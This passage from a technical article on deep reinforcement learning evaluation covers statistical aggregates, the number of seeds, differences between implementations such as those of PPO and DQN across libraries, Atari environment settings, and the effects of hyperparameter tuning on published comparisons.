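|---|---|---|---|
| The original eight | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 12 becomes 1.4 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1.1 becomes 0.7 | 1.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 both become 0 | 1.96 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

One extreme score can dominate the mean. For example, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, two algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues examined, scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond. The median is insensitive to such outliers, but also to most other changes in the scores. The interquartile mean (IQM) is a compromise that averages the middle half of the scores. On Atari 100k, it gave much narrower confidence intervals than the median and was less biased. For SPR, going from 100 runs to three shifted the expected median by 0.05 but the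 expected IQM by only 0.006.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest the *optimality gap*, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1. Scores above the target count as zero shortfall, so an algorithm can't make up for failing at one game by scoring 50 times the human level on another. For the eight original scores, the gap is 0.425.

### Performance profiles and probability of improvement

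A *performance profile* shows the whole set of scores. For each threshold $\tau$, it gives the share of runs that scored above it:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of scores above } \tau}{M \times N}$$

With $M$ games and $N$ runs per game, there are $M \times N$ scores. In the example of eight scores, four are above 0.5, three are above 1, and one is above 2. Plotting the share of scores above each threshold gives a falling curve. The curve crosses 50% at the median of the pooled scores, and if no score is negative, the area under it is their mean.

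If one algorithm's curve is higher everywhere, it is better by any of these averages. More often the curves cross. In the long version of the Atari benchmark, a larger share of IQN's runs than of Rainbow's scored above any threshold of at least twice the human level, but a smaller share scored above lower thresholds. So whether IQN beats Rainbow depends on which part of the score range a researcher cares about.

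The *probability of improvement* compares two algorithms. For each game, it pairs every run of the first algorithm with every run of the second and measures the share of pairs in which the first scores higher, with ties counting as half. If the new algorithm scored 3, 5 and 9 on a game and the old one scored 2, 4 and 6, the new one scores higher in six of the nine pairs, or 67%. The final figure is the average over all games, and 50% means that neither algorithm is more likely to score higher.

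Agarwal and colleagues calculated the probability of improvement for algorithms tested on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. UCB-DrAC had been claimed to improve on PLR, but its probability of improvement was only 40–50%. For several other claimed improvements the probability was 50–70%, which Agarwal and Castro take as a sign that some of them might be spurious.

If an algorithm is truly 2 points better and scores vary by 5 points between runs, as in the earlier example, it will win 61% of the pairs however many runs a researcher does. This percentage depends on both the size of the gain and how much scores vary between runs, so it does not mean there is a 39% chance that the gain isn't real. To judge whether a gain is real, a reader has to check whether the confidence interval around the percentage excludes 50%.

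Agarwal and colleagues also found that published gains on other benchmarks were less certain than they had appeared. In the DeepMind Control Suite, most of the algorithms they checked did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat. On the full Atari benchmark, C51 was supposedly much better than DQN, but its confidence interval overlapped heavily with that of a DQN trained with a newer optimiser. Overlap alone is weak evidence that two algorithms are equal, since an interval for the difference can exclude zero even when the individual intervals overlap. Agarwal and colleagues also noted that the original Rainbow results, including the median of 223%, came from a single run.

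### What an average hides

A confidence interval for an average shows how precisely researchers know the average, not how much individual runs differ. With enough runs, the interval shrinks almost to nothing, even if a third of the agents never learn the task.

Patterson and colleagues recommend a *tolerance interval* when the behavior of individual agents matters, not just the average. This is a range that contains, with 95% confidence, the performance of, say, 90% of all the agents the algorithm would produce. More runs make the interval more accurate, but its width does not shrink to zero.

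The IQM can hide failures completely. In the last row of the table above, a quarter of the runs fall to zero and the IQM does not change. Patterson and colleagues saw rare, catastrophic DQN failures in nearly every environment they tried. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew off into space, and in Cliff World, a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. The researchers argue that dropping such runs hides a shortcoming of the algorithm, and that the IQM makes more sense across a collection of games, where some are trivial and others nearly impossible. But even with scores pooled across 20 games, if an agent fails on a quarter of its runs, those failures can all fall in the lowest quarter, which the IQM discards.

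Combined scores also hide which games an algorithm improved on. Two algorithms can have the same IQM while one is better at shooting games and the other at mazes. A performance profile also pools the games, so readers need the results for each game to see the difference. Agarwal and colleagues published every run from their study and urge others to do the same. The choice of games can also change which algorithm wins, and a confidence interval for a fixed set of games doesn't account for that.

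### How many runs researchers use

In their 2021 review of well-known papers, Agarwal and colleagues found that five or fewer runs had been common since DQN, and that most work in the field used three to ten.

Faster simulators make it practical to do more runs. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of simulated robot tasks that run entirely on a graphics processor. The agent has to earn reward while keeping a separate measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit. On one task, a PPO run of 500 million steps takes 13 minutes. This speed let the researchers train eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight tasks and check how the results would have looked with fewer seeds.

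With three seeds, the confidence bands overlapped for most of training, so the ranking of the algorithms was unclear. On average, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and it narrowed slowly after that. With ten seeds, the number used for the main results, it ranged from about ±5% on the easiest tasks to ±30% on the hardest, where some runs never learned a useful policy.

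Tomilin and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the first five seeds. The interval does narrow most over those seeds, but a margin of 22% is still far too wide to separate two algorithms that differ by 10%. Their data also show that three seeds can mislead. On two tasks, reaching for a target with a robot arm and pushing a block, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to agree but the next 17 did not, and a reader could not have known this from the three-seed result.

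Patterson and colleagues give no single number of runs, because the number needed depends on the distribution of scores, which nobody knows in advance. They consider five runs almost always too few for strong claims, and warn that even 30 can be too few if the scores are heavily skewed. They advise researchers to plot individual runs, to include crashed or diverged runs in the results, and to report confidence intervals instead of standard errors. A band of one standard error either side of the average looks precise but contains the true value only about two-thirds of the time.

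They tested their own advice on a published comparison of SAC and DDPG on HalfCheetah, using 30 runs where the original had used five. With the settings described in the paper, SAC's average was lower than the published one. It matched once they added 10,000 random moves at the start of training, a step that appeared in the code but not in the paper. The band around the average, which stretched from the worst run to the best, was still wider than in the original, and came closest to it when they kept only the best five of the 30 seeds. Five runs will usually span a smaller range than 30, so this does not show that SAC's developers selected their seeds.

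Patterson and colleagues also recommend pairing runs to reduce the number needed. If both algorithms start from the same position in the same simulated world, some of the luck affects them equally and cancels out when a researcher subtracts one score from the other. Pairing multiplies the required number of runs by $1 - \rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between paired scores, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Pairing can help when much of the luck comes from the starting position, as in PuddleWorld. It helps little on Atari 100k, where Agarwal and colleagues found only a small correlation between two sets of DER runs that used identical seeds.

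The two groups disagree about what teams should do when they can't afford more runs. Agarwal and colleagues accept that many projects will have only a handful and want them to report how uncertain their results are. Patterson and colleagues argue that a laboratory that can afford only one rat should not publish a study of one rat. Similarly, they say, a team that can't afford enough runs on Atari should choose a smaller experiment that it can do properly.

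## Different code and different game settings under the same name

A hundred runs can establish how well one program does on one version of a task, but not whether another program with the same name would do as well, or whether two papers that report Breakout scores used the same version of the game. A paper describes an algorithm in a few equations and a list of settings. Whoever implements it has to make many further decisions, and so does whoever writes the software that connects the program to the game.

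### One algorithm, several programs

Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO and DDPG from three codebases each, with the same hyperparameters. They trained five agents per codebase for 2 million steps. With a policy network of two 64-unit layers, the average scores (plus or minus one standard error) were:

| Algorithm | Codebase | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Original | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
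| TRPO | rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| TRPO | OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |
| DDPG | OpenAI Baselines | 4,198 ± 606 | 1,632 ± 459 |
| DDPG | rllab++ | 2,771 ± 535 | 593 ± 155 |
| DDPG | rllab | 1,573 ± 385 | 749 ± 271 |

John Schulman, the lead author of TRPO, also worked on Baselines, OpenAI's public collection of reinforcement learning code. Even so, the Baselines version of TRPO scored only about a tenth as much as the original code on HalfCheetah, though the two were about equal on Hopper. A new algorithm that scored 1,500 on HalfCheetah would look much better than TRPO if compared with the rllab or Baselines version, but worse if compared with the original.

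Five runs is a small sample, and the same researchers had shown that two groups of five TRPO runs on HalfCheetah can score very differently by chance. But chance is a poor explanation for the Hopper results, because rllab's TRPO scored less than half as much as the other two versions with each of the several policy networks the researchers tested.

### Which part of PPO made the gain

PPO came out in 2017 and scored higher than TRPO. Researchers mostly credited its new training objective. For each action the agent has tried, PPO compares the action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one:

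$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

Training then maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here $A$, the advantage, estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's average, and "clip" keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a good action from 10% to 12% improves the objective, but raising it above 12% has no further benefit.

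*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identifies nine other changes in OpenAI's released PPO code that the TRPO baselines lacked. The PPO paper barely describes some of them and leaves out others. The code rescales rewards by a running measure of their spread, shifts and scales observations to a standard range, and caps extreme rewards, observations and gradients. It starts the networks from specially scaled weights, uses tanh functions between the layers, and lowers the learning rate during training on some tasks. It also limits how far each update can move the value network, a second network that estimates future reward.

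Most of these changes would work just as well in TRPO. Engstrom and colleagues therefore built the two missing combinations, PPO without the coding details and TRPO with them, and trained at least 80 agents for each figure:

| Task | TRPO, plain | PPO, plain | TRPO with details | PPO with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,513 |
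| Humanoid | 586 | 674 | 1,030 | 806 |

The usual comparison is between plain TRPO and PPO with all its implementation details, and PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When neither algorithm has these details, PPO trails by 56 points on Walker2d and leads by only 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. Adding the details to TRPO closes half of the original gap on Walker2d and nine-tenths on Hopper, and puts TRPO well ahead on Humanoid.

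Engstrom and colleagues' Humanoid results don't support their conclusion that the choice between PPO and TRPO has no significant effect once the implementation details are the same. PPO does better when both are plain, TRPO does better when both have the details, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. The algorithm matters on that task, but which one is better depends on the code around it. TRPO also had a small advantage in the test, because the researchers searched for its best combination of details but took PPO's from the released code.

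They also trained PPO without clipping, again searching for the best details. This version beat plain PPO on all three tasks and roughly matched full PPO on Humanoid, but on Walker2d it scored 2,867 against full PPO's 3,292. Clipping didn't reliably keep $\rho$ within its limits. At the start of each update the new policy equals the old one, so $\rho$ is 1 for every action and the clipped objective has the same slope as the unclipped one. Clipping therefore doesn't limit the first step, whose size depends on the learning rate.

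Engstrom and colleagues also had to correct their own code, and they thank Chloe Hsu for finding a bug in their first implementation of both algorithms.

### Fifty choices and 37 details

Engstrom and colleagues could test every combination of only four of the nine details. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, implemented more than 50 choices in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. They varied related choices together at random, because changing one at a time can mislead when, for example, a learning rate that is good for one batch size may be bad for another. They then looked at which values gave high scores and appeared most often among the best 5% of configurations.

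The policy's behaviour before training, which papers rarely mention, had one of the largest effects. Starting the policy network's last layer with much smaller weights, so that the untrained agent's actions hardly depend on what it observes, raised the Humanoid score by 66%. Putting observations on a standard scale was crucial on every task except Hopper. Rescaling the value network's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly harmed performance on Walker2d. Limiting the value network's updates, one of the nine details in OpenAI's code, lowered scores whatever the limit.

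PPO's objective still did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on HalfCheetah. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the comparison did not include TRPO, and the weakest of the alternatives did nothing to keep the new policy close to the old one. The rest of the program was also set up much like standard PPO, which may have helped.

Both studies used simulated robots. In the ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Huang, Dossa and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce PPO's published scores on Atari as well. Of the 37 details they listed, 13 apply everywhere, nine only to Atari, nine only to continuous control, and six to special kinds of network or action. One detail is a small constant in the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's weights. OpenAI's code sets it to 0.00001, while the PyTorch library's default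 is a thousand times smaller. The constant is neither in the PPO paper nor among the settings a user can change.

OpenAI also kept revising its official PPO code, so "the official PPO" can refer to several programs. The original paper reported a score of 274.8 on Breakout. A rewritten version scored 114.3 in OpenAI's 2018 benchmark, and the last version, from January 2020, scored about 409 when Huang and colleagues ran it. On Pong, the three versions scored 20.7, 13.7 and 20.6. A researcher who matched the 2018 code would therefore have had a much weaker baseline than one who matched the 2020 code.

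Matching the original code can also mean copying its mistakes. When a task stops because time has run out, the agent could still have earned more reward, so the training code should estimate that reward. OpenAI's PPO instead treats the cut-off as a real ending. Huang and colleagues noticed this but kept it because they wanted to reproduce the old results.

### Five PPO programs on 56 games

*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found 23 papers published between 2017 and 2024 that treated different implementations of an algorithm as equivalent. Some replaced the original code with another library's version. Others used one library for part of their experiments and a second for the rest.

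An initial small test of five DQN implementations on three Atari games produced sharply different learning curves. Two of the implementations, from the libraries Stable-Baselines3 and Dopamine, differed in small details. DQN needs four frames as input, but only one exists at the start of a game. Stable-Baselines3 fills the other three with copies of that frame, and Dopamine fills them with zeros. Stable-Baselines3 also starts reducing the agent's random moves immediately, while Dopamine does so later, which could explain why one learning curve rose earlier than the other.

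The main study compared PPO implementations from OpenAI Baselines and four popular libraries (Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou), using the same hyperparameters for all five and training each one five times on each of 56 games. The 1,400 runs used most of a budget of about 10,000 GPU hours. Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines beat the human reference score in half of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15%.

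Tianshou's developers had published a Breakout score of about 400 for their PPO, in line with the better libraries, but it did badly on that game in Hundal and colleagues' tests. When Hundal and colleagues reported the problem, the developers traced it to a misleading code example in their repository. A careful user following the instructions would therefore get similarly poor scores, although the library can do better. RLlib's developers had not responded about their PPO, and Hundal and colleagues accept that they may have configured that implementation wrongly.

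Averaged over all the games, the three stronger programs were about equal. Game by game, a standard test for differences between group averages found that they differed on nine:

| Game | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines with time limit | Still differs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 | No |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 | Yes |
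| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 | No |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 | Yes |
| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,536 | 9,654 | Yes |
| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 | Yes |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 | No |
| Video Pinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 72,581 | Yes |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 | Yes |

The researchers then read the source code line by line. Baselines used an older version of the Gym library, which let a game run for more than 108,000 frames. The other two used its successor, Gymnasium, which stops every game at 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play. Giving Baselines the same limit removed the differences on Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis. The programs also limited and averaged their gradients differently, but switching those features off changed nothing. Developers at Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL later pointed out that the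 programs also differ in how they handle time limits and in the cap on value network updates. These two differences might explain the results on the remaining six games.

Some of those six may be due to chance, since testing 56 games at the 5% level would flag about three even if the programs were identical. With the Bonferroni correction, only Atlantis, Double Dunk, Chopper Command and Krull remain significant. The time limit explains the first two, and with the limit in place the p-value for Krull rises to 0.036, which is weak evidence after so many tests. The one large difference without a tested explanation is in Chopper Command, where Baselines scored about a sixth as much as the others.

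Hundal and colleagues also repeated three experiments from a 2017 paper on reproducibility, in which Islam, Henderson and colleagues had looked for the best DDPG settings on HalfCheetah. The repeat used different code, the DDPG implementation in Stable-Baselines3. The 2017 paper had found that a network with layers of 400 and 300 units was best, but in the repeat a smaller network with two layers of 100 units did equally well. The 2017 paper had also found that leaving rewards unscaled was best, but in the repeat no reward scale beat any other. The third finding, that a batch size of 128 beats 64 and 32, held up.

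The paper describes this as flipping two of three outcomes, but both changed from a clear win to a tie, not to a loss. Each setting had five runs on one task, which can easily miss a real difference. The comparison was with the published curves, so it can't separate the effect of the new code from that of the new seeds. Rerunning the original code would have helped.

### What an Atari agent is given to play

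The time limit that doubled Baselines' score on Atlantis is a game setting, not part of PPO. An emulator runs the Atari game, and ALE passes the agent's actions to the emulator and returns the screens. Another layer of code, usually from a library such as Gymnasium or Stable-Baselines3, modifies both the actions and the screens. Castro lists more than a dozen options in these layers.

The **frame skip** is the number of frames for which the agent repeats each action. Bellemare and colleagues set it to five, and the DQN researchers changed it to four, which became standard. Running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network, so skipping lets the agent play about four times as many games in the same computing time. However, the agent can then change its action only once every four frames.

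**Frame pooling and stacking.** The console could draw only a few moving objects at once, so some games show certain objects only on every other frame. On a 1970s television, the screen's glow hid the flicker. The software imitates this effect by merging the last two frames of each skip, keeping the brighter value of each pixel. It then stacks the four most recent merged images because one image of Pong or Breakout shows the ball's position but not its direction, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

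**Action set.** The joystick has nine positions and a fire button, which makes 18 possible actions. In many games, several of these do the same thing. In Phoenix, for example, pushing the stick left, up-left or down-left has the same effect, and ALE can cut the list to eight. Most libraries use the shorter list by default, although the first ALE results used all 18 actions. Pong and Breakout have changed more than the other games because people originally played them with a paddle, a dial that moved the bat smoothly. ALE replaces the dial with fixed steps left and right.

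The Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same game. To add variety, the software usually begins each game with a random number of idle moves, up to 30. Machado and colleagues point out that this has no effect in Freeway, and that an agent can still memorise its moves after the idle ones. They prefer "sticky actions", where the software sometimes repeats the previous action.

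Reward clipping changes every reward to −1, 0 or 1 so that the same learning rate can work across games with very different scoring. The software adds up the rewards from skipped frames before clipping, so several points scored during one action also count as 1.

In many games the player has several lives. The DQN researchers ended the training episode whenever the agent lost a life, but played whole games when testing. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) describes this choice as essential to DQN's scores but barely mentioned in the DQN paper. It matters because DQN's training target is the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. If the episode continues after a lost life and the agent expects a further return of 10, the target for the fatal move is 0 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so the agent learns that losing a life is almost harmless. If the episode ends there, the target is 0.

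Ending an episode whenever the agent loses a life gives it a strong hint that other problems, such as controlling a real robot, may not offer. It can also be a drawback in games such as Breakout, where the next life starts with whatever bricks are left, so a new episode depends on how well the agent played the last one. Machado and colleagues advise ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because the loss of a life is a signal specific to games with lives and partly because earlier work had found that using it can lower scores.

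**Time limit.** A good agent can play Atlantis indefinitely. *ANO* (2026), a paper on a new method for training policies, had to add a limit of 27,000 agent steps to make the game end. The score of an agent that never dies depends mainly on how long the software lets it continue. According to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021), some papers have stopped play after 30 minutes and others after five.

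### Why the game is only partly visible

Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A single Breakout frame doesn't qualify, because two games with the ball in the same place can continue differently. Castro therefore argues that an Atari game is a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The true state is inside the emulator, and the agent gets only an observation $o_t$ that reveals part of it. With the standard settings, the agent chooses its action from the last four observations:

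$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid o_{t-3},\ o_{t-2},\ o_{t-1},\ o_t)$$

Successive observations are four frames apart, so the agent chooses each action from about a quarter of a second of play. It cannot use anything that happened earlier and left no trace on the screen. In its theory, the *Nature* paper on DQN treats the entire history of screens and actions as the state, which avoids the problem, but the network still received only four images. Reward clipping also prevents the agent from learning how large each reward was.

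Frame skip and stacking therefore determine how much of the game is hidden from the agent. Changing them changes the problem, and an algorithm with a longer memory might gain more from one version than from another. Some researchers add memory by hand. For Montezuma's Revenge, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) adds, in one phase of training, a fifth image that shows the screen when the agent last received a reward.

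Castro measured how much these settings matter by training DQN with five seeds for each variant. Changing the amount of frame skipping and stacking had a large effect on scores across Atari-5, a set of five games chosen to represent the full benchmark. Switching between the full and the reduced action set changed how hard games were, and ending episodes when a life was lost could also change scores a great deal. All of these runs used DQN, so they don't show whether the settings also change how algorithms rank.

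In an earlier experiment, the ranking of algorithms on one game changed with the settings. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, ran DQN, a simplified Rainbow and two other DQN descendants, C51 and IQN, first with each algorithm's published settings and then with one common set. The common set included sticky actions, ended episodes only at game over and changed several exploration settings. On Seaquest, C51 was far ahead with the published settings, followed by Rainbow and then IQN, but IQN led from early in training with the common settings. On Space Invaders, the order stayed the same. Each curve averaged five runs. Because several settings changed at once, the experiment can't show which of them mattered on Seaquest.

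### Defaults that differ between libraries

Most researchers take whatever settings their library provides. The common libraries agree on a great deal, including the 84-by-84 screen and the 30 idle moves, but Castro's survey of their defaults shows that they disagree about lost lives:

| Default setting | Gymnasium | Dopamine | Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a lost life | No | No | Yes |
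| Software presses fire to start the game | – | – | Yes |

The second row covers games that stay frozen until the player presses fire. Huang and colleagues found no publication that introduced this feature, and according to discussions among developers, nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knows where it came from.

Two papers can therefore both report "standard" Atari settings but use different ones. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses Gymnasium with the Stable-Baselines3 wrapper and calls ending training episodes at a lost life "the standard Atari convention". Machado and colleagues had recommended against this in 2018. *JAXtari* (2026), a new high-speed version of the benchmark, copies CleanRL's settings to make their results comparable. It therefore also ends episodes at a lost life and leaves sticky actions off.

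Settings in different software layers can also combine unintentionally. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), the game software repeated each action four times and a wrapper around it did the same, so the agents acted only once every 16 frames, or fewer than four times a second. The paper discloses this, and all its Atari runs used the same setting, so their scores can be compared fairly with each other but not with those of agents that act 15 times a second.

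### What shared code solves and what it leaves open

Henderson and colleagues urged researchers to publish their code and to check that any re-implemented baseline matches the original's scores. Researchers can find many details in released code that are missing from the paper. For instance, SAC's code begins training with 10,000 random actions, which the paper doesn't mention.

A shared library gives everyone who uses it the same implementation details. Castro, Moitra and colleagues built Dopamine for this purpose. Its first version had 12 files and a little over 2,000 lines, short enough for one person to read. Automatic tests covered 98% of the code, and a single file held all the settings for an experiment. The team also published five runs of each of their four agents on 60 games, so that other researchers could compare new results without retraining the old agents. Huang and colleagues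 wrote a complete Atari version of PPO in one file of 339 lines.

None of this makes two libraries match, and a library can also differ from its own earlier versions, as OpenAI's PPO did. Hundal and colleagues reported a fault in RLlib's version of SAC, which the developers confirmed, and found it still there a year later, after many releases. They suggest that developers routinely train the same algorithm in several libraries and compare the scores, which Tianshou's developers said they already planned to do. Castro asks authors to state the library version and every game setting, including those left at the default.

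If all teams use the same code, they share its mistakes, and comparing their results won't reveal them. For example, the cap on value network updates spread from OpenAI's PPO code to other programs, although Engstrom and colleagues found no evidence that it helped and Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it hurt performance.

Released code also doesn't show which of its parts produced a gain. The PPO code that OpenAI published in July 2017 contained the nine extra details. Measuring how much of PPO's lead came from them took another two years or more, and at least 80 training runs for each number in the comparison.

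## Tuning effort and training budget

A comparison between two algorithms can be unfair because researchers tuned one of them more, even if both run on the same code and the same version of a game, with plenty of seeds. This often happens unintentionally. A team spends months tuning its new method on a benchmark, then runs the older method with the settings from its original paper. Some of the new method's lead then comes from tuning, which might have improved the older method too.

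Tuning also produces gains that are due only to luck. Suppose the hyperparameters make no difference and the scores of single runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. A team that tries 50 settings once each and keeps the best will, on average, record a score about 11 points above the algorithm's true level, because the highest of 50 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. With five settings, the excess is about 6 points. A team that gives its new method 50 tries and the baseline five will therefore measure an average gain of about 5 points between two identical algorithms. Retraining the chosen settings with new seeds removes this false gain, but it does not remove the real advantage of a longer search.

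### SimPLe and Rainbow

The comparison that began the Atari 100k benchmark had this problem. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) introduced SimPLe, which learns to predict the next screen and reward, then trains a PPO agent almost entirely inside this learned copy of the game. For each game, it took about 100,000 steps in the real game and 15.2 million in the learned copy. They reported that SimPLe was more sample-efficient than a "highly tuned" Rainbow on almost all of the 26 games. Rainbow needed at least twice as many steps to reach the same score on more than half of the games, and more than ten times as many on Freeway.

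Kaiser and colleagues did tune Rainbow, searching over five hyperparameters and training five agents for each combination they tried. But they searched only on Pong, and they chose the settings that did best in runs of 1 million steps, ten times the budget of the final comparison. Those settings had Rainbow play 20,000 steps before it started to learn, which is 2% of a 1-million-step run but 20% of a 100,000-step run. By contrast, they compared seven versions of SimPLe across the whole set of games at 100,000 steps.

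Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, had a theoretical reason to doubt the result. Replaying a step from Rainbow's memory gives the same training example as querying a perfect model of the game for that step, so an imperfect model used in the same way shouldn't do better. But SimPLe's agent trained far more per real step. Van Hasselt et al. retuned Rainbow to learn more often, producing the agent known as DER. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, independently made a similar change and produced OTR.

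| | Rainbow as first compared with SimPLe | DER | OTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps played before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| Network updates after that | 1 every 4 steps | 1 per step | 8 per step |
| Total updates in 100,000 steps | 20,000 | about 98,000 | 640,000 |
| Rewards counted before relying on an estimate | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| Games won against the final SimPLe | 6 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 13 of 26 |

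DER matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that it beat SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games, though their table of scores shows 16. They describe only three changes in the text, but their list of settings also includes a smaller network and a higher learning rate. When they undid changes one at a time, going back to one update every four steps hurt more than shortening the multi-step return. Quadrupling the batch size instead of the number of updates also gave significantly worse results.

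That comparison used scores from SimPLe's first preprint. Kaiser and colleagues later improved SimPLe, and in their final version they call the retuned Rainbow agents "on a par" with it, at 13 games each. So neither the original claim of a clear win for SimPLe nor the opposite claim held up. Rainbow does need much less computing time. Kielak puts a full SimPLe run at more than three weeks, while OTR finishes within 24 hours on eight processor cores.

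Kielak goes further and attributes SimPLe's efficiency to the extra updates rather than the learned model. The 13–13 tie between SimPLe and DER is weak evidence for that, since the methods do well on different games. SimPLe scored 12.8 on Pong, where DER scored −19.3, and almost four times as high as DER on Crazy Climber, while DER scored more than three times as high on Frostbite. These differences would be hard to explain if the learned model contributed only extra updates, although SimPLe's use of PPO could account for some of them.

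### An old optimiser in the baseline

A baseline can also fall behind because general training methods improve. The original DQN used the RMSProp optimiser and the Huber loss, which grows more slowly than squared error when errors are large. Rainbow uses a newer optimiser, Adam.

In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) trained DQN with Adam and a squared error loss on 60 Atari games, five times per game. This combination beat DQN's original optimizer and loss on the overwhelming majority of games. On some small tasks outside Atari, where every agent used Adam, DQN with the squared error loss also beat the full Rainbow.

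Castro later summarised this as an improvement from "simply switching the optimizer", but the main comparison also changes the loss. The optimiser and the loss interact. With RMSProp, which DQN originally used, the Huber loss tended to do better than the squared error, so DQN's designers had made a sensible choice. A researcher who tested the squared error with RMSProp would have rejected it.

Rainbow's performance also depends on its optimiser. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) reports that Rainbow did worse overall with RMSProp than with Adam. Some of Rainbow's published lead over the original DQN is therefore probably due to Adam, which is not one of its six named improvements.

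### How sensitive agents are to their settings

In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) measured how much each hyperparameter matters. They varied 11 hyperparameters of PPO, eight of DQN and seven of SAC on small control problems, grid mazes and simulated robots, with five seeds for each value. The worst value of a hyperparameter performed within one standard deviation of the best in only seven of 126 cases.

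On each task, one or two hyperparameters usually accounted for most of the effect, but which ones they were varied by task. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, while the clipping limit mattered most on Pendulum, which has a single pole. A team that tunes only the learning rate, as many do, can therefore miss the setting that determines whether its baseline works.

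The random seed makes tuning hard, even though scores mostly rose and fell smoothly as a setting changed. Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO on Acrobot with two automatic methods, each with a budget of ten full training runs. Random search tries settings at random, while DEHB gives many settings a short trial and trains the promising ones for longer. The researchers then trained new agents with the chosen settings, using ten new seeds. The figures below are the average number of steps the agent needed to swing the pendulum up, so lower is better. An agent that never succeeds scores 500.

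| Seeds used for tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

With one, three or five tuning seeds, DEHB did better than random search on those seeds, but the settings it found did much worse on new ones. With one tuning seed, they did almost five times worse on new seeds than on the tuning seed. Tuning on more seeds helped random search, up to a point, but didn't solve the problem for DEHB on this task. A paper that reports its own method on the tuning seeds and its baselines on new ones could therefore show a large gain even if its method is no better. Eimer and colleagues note that researchers rarely report which seeds they used for tuning and which for testing.

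They recommend giving every method, including the baselines, the same tuning budget and search range, and reporting scores only from seeds not used in tuning. This need not take many runs. Trying every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters takes 2,187 runs, but on three Procgen games DEHB ranked slightly ahead of a leading algorithm's hand-tuned settings with a budget of 64 runs, compared with the 810 that the algorithm's designers had used.

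Researchers can look for one group of settings that works on all tasks instead of tuning for each one, but their conclusions can then depend on which tasks they use for tuning. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes 10,000 simulated experiments in which the experimenter tunes on two randomly chosen environments and compares algorithms on all six. The conclusions varied between experiments, even with 100 seeds for each setting. They varied noticeably less with three tuning environments, and more with two environments and only three seeds. By this standard, Kaiser and colleagues' search on Pong alone was a very small sample. Castro also cites a large 2024 study by Ceron and colleagues, who found that hyperparameters strongly affect algorithms' scores and ranking.

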